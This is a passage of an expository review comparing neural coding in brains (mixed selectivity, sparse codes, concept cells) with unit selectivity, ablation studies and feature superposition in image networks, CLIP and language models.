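Most of these experiments covered only one or two regions of the cortex. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a public dataset of recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all made during the same task. *Nature* published the final version on 15 July 2026, and *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*, from the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, describes it.

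The mice turned a wheel to move a striped patch from one side of a screen to the centre for a water reward. For long stretches of trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could learn which side to expect. Posani and colleagues fitted a model that predicted the firing of 13,733 neurons from eight variables: the expected side, the actual side, the contrast of the patch, the mouse's choice, whether it got the reward, and its wheel, whisker and licking movements. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers.

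If neurons were specialists, the profiles in a region should form separate clusters, such as one for licking and one for the visual stimulus. A clustering program will find groups in almost any cloud of points, so the researchers also ran it on artificial neurons drawn from a single smooth cloud with the same averages and correlations. They counted a region as clustered only if its real neurons formed clearly tighter groups than the artificial ones. The three clustered regions were the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and one part of the primary area for touch. Clustering weakened from the sensory areas towards areas involved in cognition (correlation −0.63). When the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, they again found clusters, because neurons in different regions have different typical profiles.

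Posani and colleagues also measured how evenly each region's activity spreads over different directions, using

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

This ratio has the same form as the Treves–Rolls sparseness formula, with the variance along each direction in place of the firing rate and sums in place of averages. If the activity has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in each of two others, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, meaning about two effective dimensions. The ratio rose from sensory to cognitive areas and was lower in regions with tighter clusters. Clustering limits how many ways the activity can vary. In the extreme case, if all the neurons in a region belonged to three groups of identical cells, the region would in effect have three neurons, and its activity could vary in at most three ways.

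The final measure resembles the one from the monkey study. The researchers combined four of the variables into 16 conditions and merged any that a region's activity did not distinguish, which left between 5 and 16. They repeatedly divided these conditions at random into two equal groups and tested whether a weighted sum of that activity could separate the groups. In almost every region, it succeeded for more than 90% of the divisions. The test was fairly lenient, because 65% accuracy counted as success and guessing would give 50%.

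Stefano Fusi, who helped lead the study and also worked on the monkey task, says in a release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, that specialised neurons exist but "they're not the rule". The test supports this for the variables in this task. A cloud without clusters can still contain some neurons that respond to only one variable. The release also reports that neurons rarely duplicate one another's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a local code that has many identical copies of each cell.

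The study provides much less evidence about cells for familiar people or things. The mice saw one kind of stimulus on two sides of a screen, so a neuron for a particular cage-mate would have had nothing to respond to. The researchers also excluded neurons whose firing the model could not predict well enough from the eight variables. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removes cells that might respond to something outside the experiment. The nearly silent neurons in the human temporal lobe present a similar problem.

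Other tasks may reveal other groups of neurons. *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, by Lang, Zheng and colleagues, describes distinct types of neurons in the taste cortex of mice that had to make decisions about tastes, whereas Posani and colleagues found no significant clusters in that region when the task was visual. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) reports another study, which found clusters in the prefrontal cortex that perform the same computation in different tasks. An analysis of a single task could not have detected them. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Fusi acknowledges that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, real-world situation. He advises against reducing a neuron to the label someone has given it, and this applies equally to polysemantic units in artificial networks.

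Measures of dimensionality, such as the participation ratio, also need careful reading because they don't reveal how many things the neurons are representing. An essay in The Transmitter compares neural activity to a printed sheet folded into an origami crane. The crane takes up three dimensions, but the text on it has only two, and nobody can read it without unfolding the paper. In this analogy, the participation ratio describes the crane rather than the text.

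### Songs, smells and moving dots

Some of the sparsest codes recorded come from birds and insects. A male zebra finch sings one short song thousands of times with little variation. In *An ultra-sparse code underlies the generation of neural sequences in a songbird* (2002), Hahnloser, Kozhevnikov and Fee recorded from HVC, a forebrain region that drives the song. Each neuron they identified as sending signals to the next motor area, RA, fired only one burst per song, at a precise moment. The burst contained a few impulses and lasted about 6 milliseconds. Different neurons burst at different moments. The researchers called this a temporal analogue of the grandmother cell.

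Even in an "ultra-sparse" code, many neurons can represent the same moment. If 20,000 such neurons spread their 6-millisecond bursts evenly over a 600-millisecond song, about 200 are active at any time. But each neuron represents only one moment, so this is a local code with duplicates, like the one localists propose for faces. There is also good evidence that the bird uses this code. When Long and Fee (2008) cooled HVC by a few degrees, the whole song slowed down by up to 45%, while the individual sounds hardly changed. Cooling RA had no such effect on timing.

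In insects, signals about odours pass from a relay called the antennal lobe to the mushroom body, which stores memories of odours. Perez-Orive and colleagues (2002) found in locusts that each odour activates a large share of the relay neurons but very few of the mushroom body's principal neurons, the Kenyon cells, which usually fire only one or two impulses in response. A fruit fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and an odour activates roughly 5% of them, or about 100. This code is sparse, but it is also distributed because most of these cells respond to more than one odour.

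Lin and colleagues (2014) tested whether the fly needs this sparseness. A single large inhibitory neuron normally keeps most Kenyon cells quiet. When they disrupted its effect, more cells responded to each odour and the patterns for different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to distinguish two very different odours, but not two similar ones. The theory of overlapping patterns predicts this result, and few other experiments come as close to showing that behaviour depends on sparse coding.

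Studies of vertebrate senses provide a different kind of evidence that a behaviour may need few neurons. William Newsome and colleagues showed monkeys a field of dots, most moving at random, and had the animals report which of two opposite directions the rest were moving in. Meanwhile, they recorded from single neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where cells respond most strongly to particular directions of motion. They then calculated how often an observer could give the right answer from one neuron's impulses alone. On average, a single neuron was about as reliable as the monkey (Britten and colleagues published the full comparison in 1992).

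The comparison somewhat overstates the neuron's performance, because the researchers matched the position, speed and direction of the dots to whichever neuron they were recording from and counted its impulses over two full seconds, possibly longer than the monkey needed to decide. Even so, it is surprising that a monkey with so many MT neurons does no better than one of them. This is partly because the neurons share noise. If 100 neurons varied independently, averaging them would make the signal ten times clearer relative to the noise. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) measured an average correlation of 0.12 between neighbouring neurons. With that correlation, averaging 100 neurons makes the signal only 2.8 times clearer, and averaging any number of them would make it less than three times clearer.

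So the monkey could be pooling many neurons and gaining little from it, and its choices suggest that it does pool them. When the dots were ambiguous, a single neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice about 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. If the monkey had been relying on that neuron alone, the prediction would have been nearly perfect.

### Decoding, silencing and stimulation

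An observer can read the direction of the dots from one MT neuron, but the monkey evidently doesn't rely on that neuron alone. Similarly, researchers can decode the direction of a reach from the population vector, but the brain may not use that vector. Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that neurons which simply drive muscles would yield much the same population vector, because the direction of a reach is closely related to the forces that produce it. MacLean and Hatsopoulos write that an encoding population contains more than one neuron, but that it remains unclear how many.

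Silencing neurons is a better test, and in at least one study it contradicted what the recordings suggested. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and from LIP, an area of the parietal cortex, while monkeys judged moving dots. Neurons in LIP seemed to accumulate evidence during the trial, and their firing was strongly correlated with the monkey's choice. In MT the correlation was weak. The recordings therefore suggested that LIP makes the decision, but the monkeys judged the dots as well as before when LIP was silenced with a drug, and much worse when MT was silenced.

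The study of mice in the virtual maze showed that the animals needed a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas, most of all when they had to combine the remembered cue with the one in front of them. But silencing an area stops all its neurons, so it can't show that the mouse relied on the ones with mixed selectivity. Evidence from artificial networks can also fall short of showing what the network relies on. Researchers often train a simple classifier, or probe, to read some property from a network's activity, but its success doesn't show that the network uses that property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. For the strongest claims, they require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

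*Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex* (Houweling and Brecht, 2008) tested whether rats can detect the firing of a single neuron. The researchers first trained rats to lick for a reward whenever they felt a weak electric current that activated many neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then used a fine glass electrode next to a single cell to make it alone fire a short train of impulses, and mixed these trials with trials without stimulation. The rats licked more often when the cell fired, but the effect was small and varied greatly from cell to cell. On average, stimulation produced an extra response in about 5% of trials.

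One cell among millions can affect what an animal does, which rules out the view that single neurons are too weak to matter. But this doesn't show that the cell stood for anything in particular. The rats had learned to report any unusual activity in that patch of cortex, so their reports couldn't distinguish the feeling of one whisker from that of another, or from a sense that something was different. The cell's impulses also spread to the thousands of neurons it connects to, so the rats may have been detecting a disturbance in a population.

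Later work with light-sensitive neurons suggests that reliable detection takes more than one cell. Dalgleish and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, activated chosen sets of neurons in the whisker cortex of mice. The mice began to notice the activation at about 14 neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. Both numbers are tiny for a region of this size, but the mice had practised the task and, again, only had to report that something had happened.

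To learn what neurons stand for, an experimenter needs an animal that can respond differently to different stimuli. Marshel and colleagues (2019) trained mice to distinguish two orientations of a striped pattern, then used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex that preferred one of them. The mice responded as if they had seen the corresponding pattern. The activity spread to other neurons with the same preference, so the result applies to groups of similar cells and doesn't isolate the contribution of any one cell. The equivalent experiment for a concept cell would be to activate it alone, with nothing on the screen, and ask the patient who came to mind.

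## Selective units in small networks and image networks

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, present every item the network has learned, switch off any unit, and train a new copy under different conditions. This lets them test when highly selective units appear and whether the network's performance depends on them, which is rarely possible in a brain.

Like a simplified model neuron, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total to produce its activation. Units are grouped into layers, each of which usually takes its inputs from the layer before, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a program compares its output with the correct one and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over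 many examples, the hidden units come to respond to whatever helps reduce the errors, without anyone choosing in advance what that will be.

### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained networks to remember lists of words. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Bowers's university, describes the simulations. Each network had 200 hidden units and read three-letter words such as "gus", one at a time. The hidden layer received its own previous activity as well as each new word, which let the network retain earlier words. After the last word, the network had to switch on the output units for all the words in the list, in any order. Some networks trained only on single words, and others on lists of three, five or seven.

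The researchers then presented single words and recorded the hidden units. Activations ran from 0 to 1, and a unit counted as localist for a word if its activation was at least 0.5 higher, or at least 0.5 lower, for that word than for every other word. With a vocabulary of 30 words, networks trained on single words usually had no localist units. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and heavily overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a localist unit. With 300 words, which outnumbered the hidden units, localist units for letters appeared instead. Networks had no letter units after training on single words, about six after lists of three, and 28 after lists of five or seven.

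The superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity of blended patterns, could explain this. A network that is given one word at a time needs only 30 distinguishable patterns. If it has to remember seven of the 30 words at once, there are 2,035,800 possible lists, and the blend for each list has to switch on the right seven outputs and no others. Suppose the blend for "gus" and "ban" also switches on the output for "bop" because the patterns overlap. Training changes the weights to reduce this error, for example by making the patterns share fewer units. Such errors don't occur with single words, so there is less pressure to separate the patterns.

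Letter units solve only part of the problem. The words "ban" and "cop" contain the same six letters as "can" and "bop", so letter units alone can't show which pair was in the list. This is the yellow-Volkswagen problem again, and it may be one reason the networks got only about 20% of the seven-word lists right with the larger vocabulary.

In a follow-up, Bowers and colleagues trained networks to recall lists of up to nine words in order. Letter units appeared only in networks trained on lists from a 300-word vocabulary. These networks could recall lists of new words, which counts against the view that generalisation requires a distributed code. Networks trained on lists from a 30-word vocabulary learned no selective units and recalled new words very poorly. The researchers think these networks resolved ambiguous blends by favouring familiar words, a strategy that wouldn't work with 300.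 If so, having to hold several words at once doesn't always lead to selective units.

The researchers also removed the selective units one at a time. On average, removing a unit that switched on for a letter made the network fail on about 25% of words containing that letter, and on almost no others. But the size of the effect had little to do with selectivity. Removing the most selective unit, which responded to the letter i with a score of 0.99, made no difference, while removing another i unit, with a score of only 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing an i. Other i units might have compensated for the loss of the most selective one, but the only unit for x was also unnecessary. Martin interprets the partial failures as a sign that these units belonged to distributed codes.

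Martin also tried to replicate the 2014 result and could not. No unit reached the 0.5 criterion after training, longer lists did not produce more selective units, and the larger vocabulary produced fewer of them. One set of networks used units with gates that control what they store and forget. These networks perfectly recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary, but none of their units met even a much looser criterion.

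The replication was not exact, because networks with the original settings failed to learn the task when Martin tried them in newer software. One difference may be the starting weights, which were unusually large in 2014. With similarly large random weights and the small vocabulary, 35 to 42 of 200 units met the looser criterion for words before training, compared with 40 to 45 afterwards. The superposition catastrophe may therefore encourage selective units in some networks, but others can solve the same task without them.

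### Selective units without word lists

Selective units can also appear in networks that process one item at a time. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten categories. All members of a category shared a block of ones, and the rest of each string was random. They counted a hidden unit as selective if its activations for one category did not overlap with those for the other nine. Usually between 0 and 10% of hidden units met this criterion.

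The number depended on the data and on the training:

- Selective units became rarer as the researchers deleted more of the block that a category's members shared, and disappeared when about 40% of it was missing.
- They almost disappeared when the output layer had one unit for each category instead of a distributed pattern.
- Their average number rose from 18 to 74 when training switched off a random 90% of the hidden units at each step, a technique called dropout.

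The last result seems odd, because distributed codes are supposed to cope better with damage. Gale, Martin and Bowers explain it using a dropout rate of 20%. A code spread over many units loses about a fifth of its information each time dropout is applied, whereas a single dedicated unit stays intact four times out of five, and a few duplicates make it unlikely that all copies are lost at once. However, the selective units may have been detecting blocks of ones that the researchers had built into the data, and photographs contain no such blocks.

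Faces are a more realistic test. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) reports a network that learned to give the same output for different photographs of a person. The network was given one photograph at a time, and 16 of its 500 hidden units fired selectively for one face. Networks that learned arbitrary pairs of random patterns used distributed codes instead.

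Bowers also describes recordings from a model of reading designed with one unit for each of about 30,000 words. The unit for "dog" responded above its resting level to about 50 words, including "log" and "fog". Waydo and colleagues had estimated that a concept cell responds to between 50 and 150 things, so Bowers argues that their estimate is compatible with a local code. The argument is fair as far as the number of things is concerned, but the "dog" unit responds most strongly to "dog", whereas the responses of real concept cells to two different people seldom differed clearly in strength.

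### The cat neuron and the object detectors

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a large network on ten million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. One unit came to respond strongly to cats' faces, which was good evidence that a network can learn to recognize cats without labels. The press called it the cat neuron, but it was a poor cat detector when used alone. It sorted test pictures into cats and other things with about 75% accuracy, while always answering "not a cat" would have scored about 65%.

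Most image networks of the following years were convolutional, meaning that each unit in their early and middle layers applies the same weights at every position in the picture to produce a map of where its preferred pattern occurs. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues looked for object detectors in two such networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms. They took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most strongly and asked people what the relevant parts had in common. If more than 75% showed the same thing, such as a lamp, the unit counted as a detector. They found many detectors, including some in the scene network, which was not trained to name objects.

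*Network Dissection* (2017) automated the labelling. It uses pictures in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a concept, such as a lamp or a bus, and compares the marked area with the area where a unit is active. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover together, and a unit counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04. This is a low bar, because two equally large areas need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass it. Still, single units matched the concepts better than random mixtures of units did, so the labels were not arbitrary.

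### Five scores for one unit

Much of the later disagreement was about how to measure selectivity. Suppose researchers show a network 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show a certain grandmother, and one hidden unit responds as follows:

| Activation | Pictures of the grandmother | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |
| 0 | 30 | 9,600 |

Precision is the share of a unit's most activating pictures that belong to one category. The unit's ten strongest responses are all to pictures of the grandmother, so its precision for the top ten is 100%.

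Class selectivity is (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the unit's average activation for the category and B is its average for everything else. Here A is 4 and B is about 0.15, so the score is 0.93 out of a possible 1. The score is high because the unit is silent for most other pictures, which keeps B close to zero.

Localist selectivity is much stricter. It subtracts the highest activation for any picture of something else from the lowest activation for a picture of the grandmother, which gives 0 − 5 = −5. A unit counts as localist only if its score is positive. A softer version measures the share of the grandmother's pictures that activate the unit more strongly than any picture of something else does, which is 10% here.

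Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold. If an activation of 5 or more counts as "grandmother", the unit reaches that level for 70 of her 100 pictures (70%) and 300 of the 9,900 others (3%), so its informedness is 0.67. Yet 300 of the 370 pictures that reach the threshold show something else, so identifying her by this unit's activation would be wrong about 81% of the time.

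The unit is therefore an excellent grandmother detector by precision and class selectivity, a fair one by informedness, and not one by localist selectivity. Precision and class selectivity are high because both are largely unaffected by the grandmother pictures that the unit misses and by its many moderate responses to other people.

### Are there object detectors in image networks?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied all these measures to more than 5,000 hidden units in AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the 721,536 photographs the network classified correctly. In one layer, 1,487 units had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any layer was localist. The best score on the softer version was 8%, for a unit that preferred monarch butterflies.

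Another butterfly unit easily qualified as a detector by the 2015 criterion, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 photographs of monarchs did not activate it at all. At the best threshold for detecting monarchs, its informedness was 0.82, yet over 99% of the photographs above that threshold showed something else.

That last figure is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. If a unit responded to every monarch and to only 5% of the other photographs, about 97% of the photographs it responded to would still show something else. The monarchs it missed are better evidence that the unit was not a butterfly detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responded to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things.

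They also tested three units in newer networks that *Network Dissection* had rated as the best bus detectors. None reached a precision of 75%, and one scored zero. The test may underestimate the units' precision a little, because each photograph had only one label. If a bus stood in the background of a picture labelled as something else, a correct response would have counted as a false alarm.

In a separate experiment, a program generated images that strongly activated a given unit, and people said whether these images had an object in common. At least 80% of people saw a common object for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the hidden units in the two layers tested. Engineers build the output layer with one unit for each category, so its local code doesn't show what networks learn by themselves. In the 2018 experiments, an output layer of this kind made selective hidden units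 less common.

### Removing selective units

A unit could be a poor detector and still be important to the network, so researchers test its importance by removing, or ablating, it and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much its removal harmed accuracy. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks that had to memorise partly random ones. The networks that did well on new pictures depended less on single units. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

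*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can sharply reduce accuracy on a few categories. For example, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on just one of 1,000 equally common categories, from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units in a network mattered for most categories, some for particular ones, and some for none.

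These results refute the strongest reading of the 2018 finding, that single units hardly matter. However, Martin tested whether a unit matters most for the category it seems to prefer and found only a weak relationship. Removing a unit rarely did the most damage to recognition of the category for which it was most selective. A unit that responds strongly to butterflies and moderately to several kinds of bird might be essential for recognising one of the birds, if the network has many other ways to recognise a butterfly.

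Removing a unit from a trained network also can't show whether the network could have learned without selective units. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this in 2020 by penalizing class selectivity during training. One network became about two percentage points more accurate, and another lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5. Rewarding selectivity made the networks less accurate. Image networks can therefore do without much of their class selectivity. However, they sort one picture at a time, so the problem that Bowers thinks makes selective units useful doesn't arise.

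### CLIP's units for people and themes

The units that most resemble concept cells are in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. It trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, learning to give each picture an output similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions.

Gabriel Goh and colleagues examined the picture network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit near the end of the network responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, pictures of the word "spider", and pictures of real spiders. Other units responded to the faces, drawings and written names of particular people, including Donald Trump. Some responded to broader themes, such as an emotion or a region of the world.

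Such units may arise because the network is trained to match images to captions. A photograph of Trump, a cartoon of him and a campaign sign with his name look very different, but their captions are likely to share words. The network can match all three to their captions more easily if they activate some of the same units. Captions for images of Trump also often mention his colleagues and slogans, so a unit that responds to these too may help.

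| | CLIP's person units | Concept cells |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and drawings | Respond to both | Respond to both |
| Written name | Respond to a picture of it | Some respond |
| Spoken name | CLIP takes no sound | Some respond |
| Related people | Often respond, more weakly | Some respond, often about as strongly |
| Related themes | Respond to symbols, slogans and places | Respond to things with similar meanings or personal associations |
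| New associations | Require more training | Can appear after a few trials |

CLIP's Trump unit responded most strongly to pictures of him, and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. It also responded to political symbols like "Make America Great Again" hats. A unit for Hitler responded to Nazi symbols and German food. Concept cells also respond to associated things, such as two actresses from *Friends*, but the tendency seems stronger in CLIP. However, researchers can show CLIP millions of pictures and a patient only a hundred or so, which makes it much easier to find a unit's weaker responses than a neuron's.

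CLIP has no episodic memory, yet some of its units respond alike to a person's face and name, and to related people. A system can learn such responses simply because these things tend to occur together, so finding them in concept cells is weak evidence that the cells serve episodic memory. Better evidence is that concept cells can link a relative to the Eiffel Tower after a person sees the two together once, which CLIP can't do.

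CLIP must represent most of the people it can recognise by combinations of units, so at best it has a local code for a few celebrities within a mostly distributed one. The layer that Goh and colleagues studied has 2,560 units, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Which people had their own units varied between versions of CLIP, and Trump was the only one with a unit in every version they examined.

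Units that respond to both words and pictures can also cause errors. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. People also read the label but still see an apple. The human brain evidently represents the object and the word separately somewhere, even though some concept cells respond to both.

### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

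Researchers choose labels like "Trump unit" after looking at the pictures that activate the unit, so they may see a pattern that isn't there. A fairer test is whether other people can use the pattern to predict the unit's response to new pictures. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to compare single units with patterns of activity over many units.

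In each trial, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For the multi-unit patterns, the researchers used a method that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few recurring, non-negative patterns. For each unit, they found ten such patterns in the layer's responses to the 300 pictures that activated the unit most, and tested the pattern that was most often the strongest.

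In the first experiment, if the strongly activating pictures showed fish and the weakly activating ones showed monkeys, people could pick the new picture of a fish without knowing what about fish activated the unit. For the later experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating pictures from the same or related categories. About 130 people completed each experiment successfully.

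| Network and test | Single units | Multi-unit patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If we assume that people either recognised the pattern or guessed, the score of 76.2% for single units means they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and the score of 85.1% for multi-unit patterns means about 70%. The multi-unit patterns were easier to understand, but people could also make sense of many single units. The multi-unit patterns affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the single units did, so they were not clearer because the researchers had chosen unimportant ones.

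ResNet50 also seemed easier to understand than the other network when the researchers used multi-unit patterns, although the two networks' scores did not differ significantly with single units. ResNet50's patterns were spread over more units, so a test of single units may have missed more of what it represents. The researchers admit that they only partly solved the problem with categories, and they tested one pattern per unit rather than a complete set for each layer.

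This kind of test also shares a weakness with precision, because participants see only the pictures that activate a unit most. The invented grandmother unit would score very well because its ten strongest responses are all to her, and the task would not reveal the 300 other pictures that activate it moderately. A high score therefore shows that people can recognise what activates a unit most, but a grandmother-cell hypothesis requires much more than that.

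Other studies also favour combinations of units. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most, were significantly easier to interpret than its units. They recommend against explaining such networks unit by unit.

Newer tests are more demanding for participants. In Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), people had to predict where in a new picture a feature would be active. The features were again patterns over many units, this time from vision transformers, a newer type of image network that compares patches of a picture with one another. Networks that had learned without human labels, and large general-purpose ones, were consistently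 harder to interpret than networks trained on labelled categories. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds a second task, in which people describe in words what a feature represents. A person could pass the first task by noticing that a feature is always active on the upper part of a face, but fail the second if they couldn't say whether it responded to eyes, glasses or grey hair.

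## How language models store more features than they have neurons

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In the standard design, the transformer, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads from this list, does a calculation and adds the result back. Some layers, called MLP layers, contain units like those in image networks, and researchers usually call these units neurons.

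Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) examined 50 random neurons from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation for how a network can represent more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". The features have to share units, so each unit responds to several of them. This arrangement is called feature superposition. It is different from the superposition catastrophe, though ambiguous blends of patterns also limit how well it can work.

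### Two features in one dimension

The theory treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations, much as each face-patch neuron has an axis in a space of faces. The activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f is the list of feature values, most of which are zero for any one input, h is the list of activations, and each column w of the table W is the direction of one feature. If there are no more features than dimensions, all the directions can be at right angles, and each feature can be read without picking up any of the others. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another, which researchers call interference.

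In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Let f₁ be 1 if a text mentions the grandmother and 0 if it doesn't, and let f₂ do the same for a Volkswagen. With weights of +1 and −1, the shared dimension holds the value h = f₁ − f₂. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can then recover f₁ from h and f₂ from −h, as long as the text doesn't mention both.

| The text mentions | h | Grandmother: max(h, 0) | Volkswagen: max(−h, 0) |
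|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grandmother only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Volkswagen only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. The two features cancel there, so a text about the grandmother's Volkswagen looks the same as a text that mentions neither her nor the car.

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Both are present with probability p², and both readouts are then wrong, so sharing the dimension produces an average of 2p² errors per text. Reserving the dimension for the grandmother and always answering that there is no Volkswagen produces an average of p errors per text. Sharing produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half. If each feature appears in 1% of texts, sharing produces 0.0002 errors per text and reserving the dimension produces 0.01, or 50 times as many.

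This works only because of the rectifier. Shi and colleagues show in their survey of feature superposition that a readout that only multiplies h by a weight and adds a constant can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. For rare features, the best such readout gives the grandmother about ½ when a text mentions only her, and about −½ when it mentions only a Volkswagen.

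Networks can learn to share dimensions this way. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

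### How many features fit

The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large space can represent many more features than it has dimensions, as long as not too many are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with three colours in two dimensions. If red, green and blue point 120° apart, equal amounts of all three cancel. A dark red with a red value of 1/3 therefore has the same representation as a salmon pink with 2/3 more of each colour. If a colour can contain at most two of the three, every colour has its own representation.

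The width (number of dimensions) a layer needs also depends on how the features are read. If at most k of d features are active at once and the directions are well chosen, the widths in the table are enough, up to a constant factor.

| How the features are read | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums, for every input | k² log d |
| Weighted sums and a rectifier, for every input | k² log d |
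| Weighted sums and a rectifier, for almost all random inputs | k log d |
| A search for the sparsest combination that fits, for every input | k log(d/k) |

The first and last rows come from Shi and colleagues, and the middle two come from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who ask only which features are on. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width in the first two rows and roughly doubles it in the last two. The total number of features matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. The next layer of a network also computes weighted sums followed by a simple function, so the middle rows are probably the best guide to what a network can use, though they don't show that training finds directions this good.

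### Polysemantic units without superposition

Units can be polysemantic even if no features overlap. Suppose one unit responds only to the grandmother and another only to a Volkswagen. If we rotate both directions by 45°, the grandmother's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the Volkswagen's becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles. When both features are present, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the readout for the grandmother is 0 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which is correct. The rotation loses no information, and the two dimensions still hold only two features.

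Features have a reason to line up with units in an MLP layer, because each unit applies a function such as a rectifier to its own summed input. Elhage and colleagues see no such reason in the residual stream, where one could rotate all the directions and undo the rotation in the weights that read them without changing the model's behavior. Polysemantic units can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can assign several features to the same unit, and that training can leave them there even if the network has enough units for each feature to have its own.

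Polysemantic units are therefore not enough to show that a model has more features than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found more specific evidence in the early layers of language models. Neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, but for one compound, the summed activations of three neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other phrases. Overlapping directions would produce this result, though the researchers did not try to count the features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from superposition.

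### Which brain code it resembles

Feature superposition is a distributed code in neuroscientists' terms, because features share units. Unlike mixed selectivity, the theory of superposition is about how many separate features can share a space.

Few of the features are active for any one token, so the code is sparse over features, but it need not be sparse over units. If 100 features are active and each is spread over the whole layer, nearly every unit will have some activity, and a researcher who recorded the units might see a dense code. In the hippocampus, by contrast, few neurons fire at a time.

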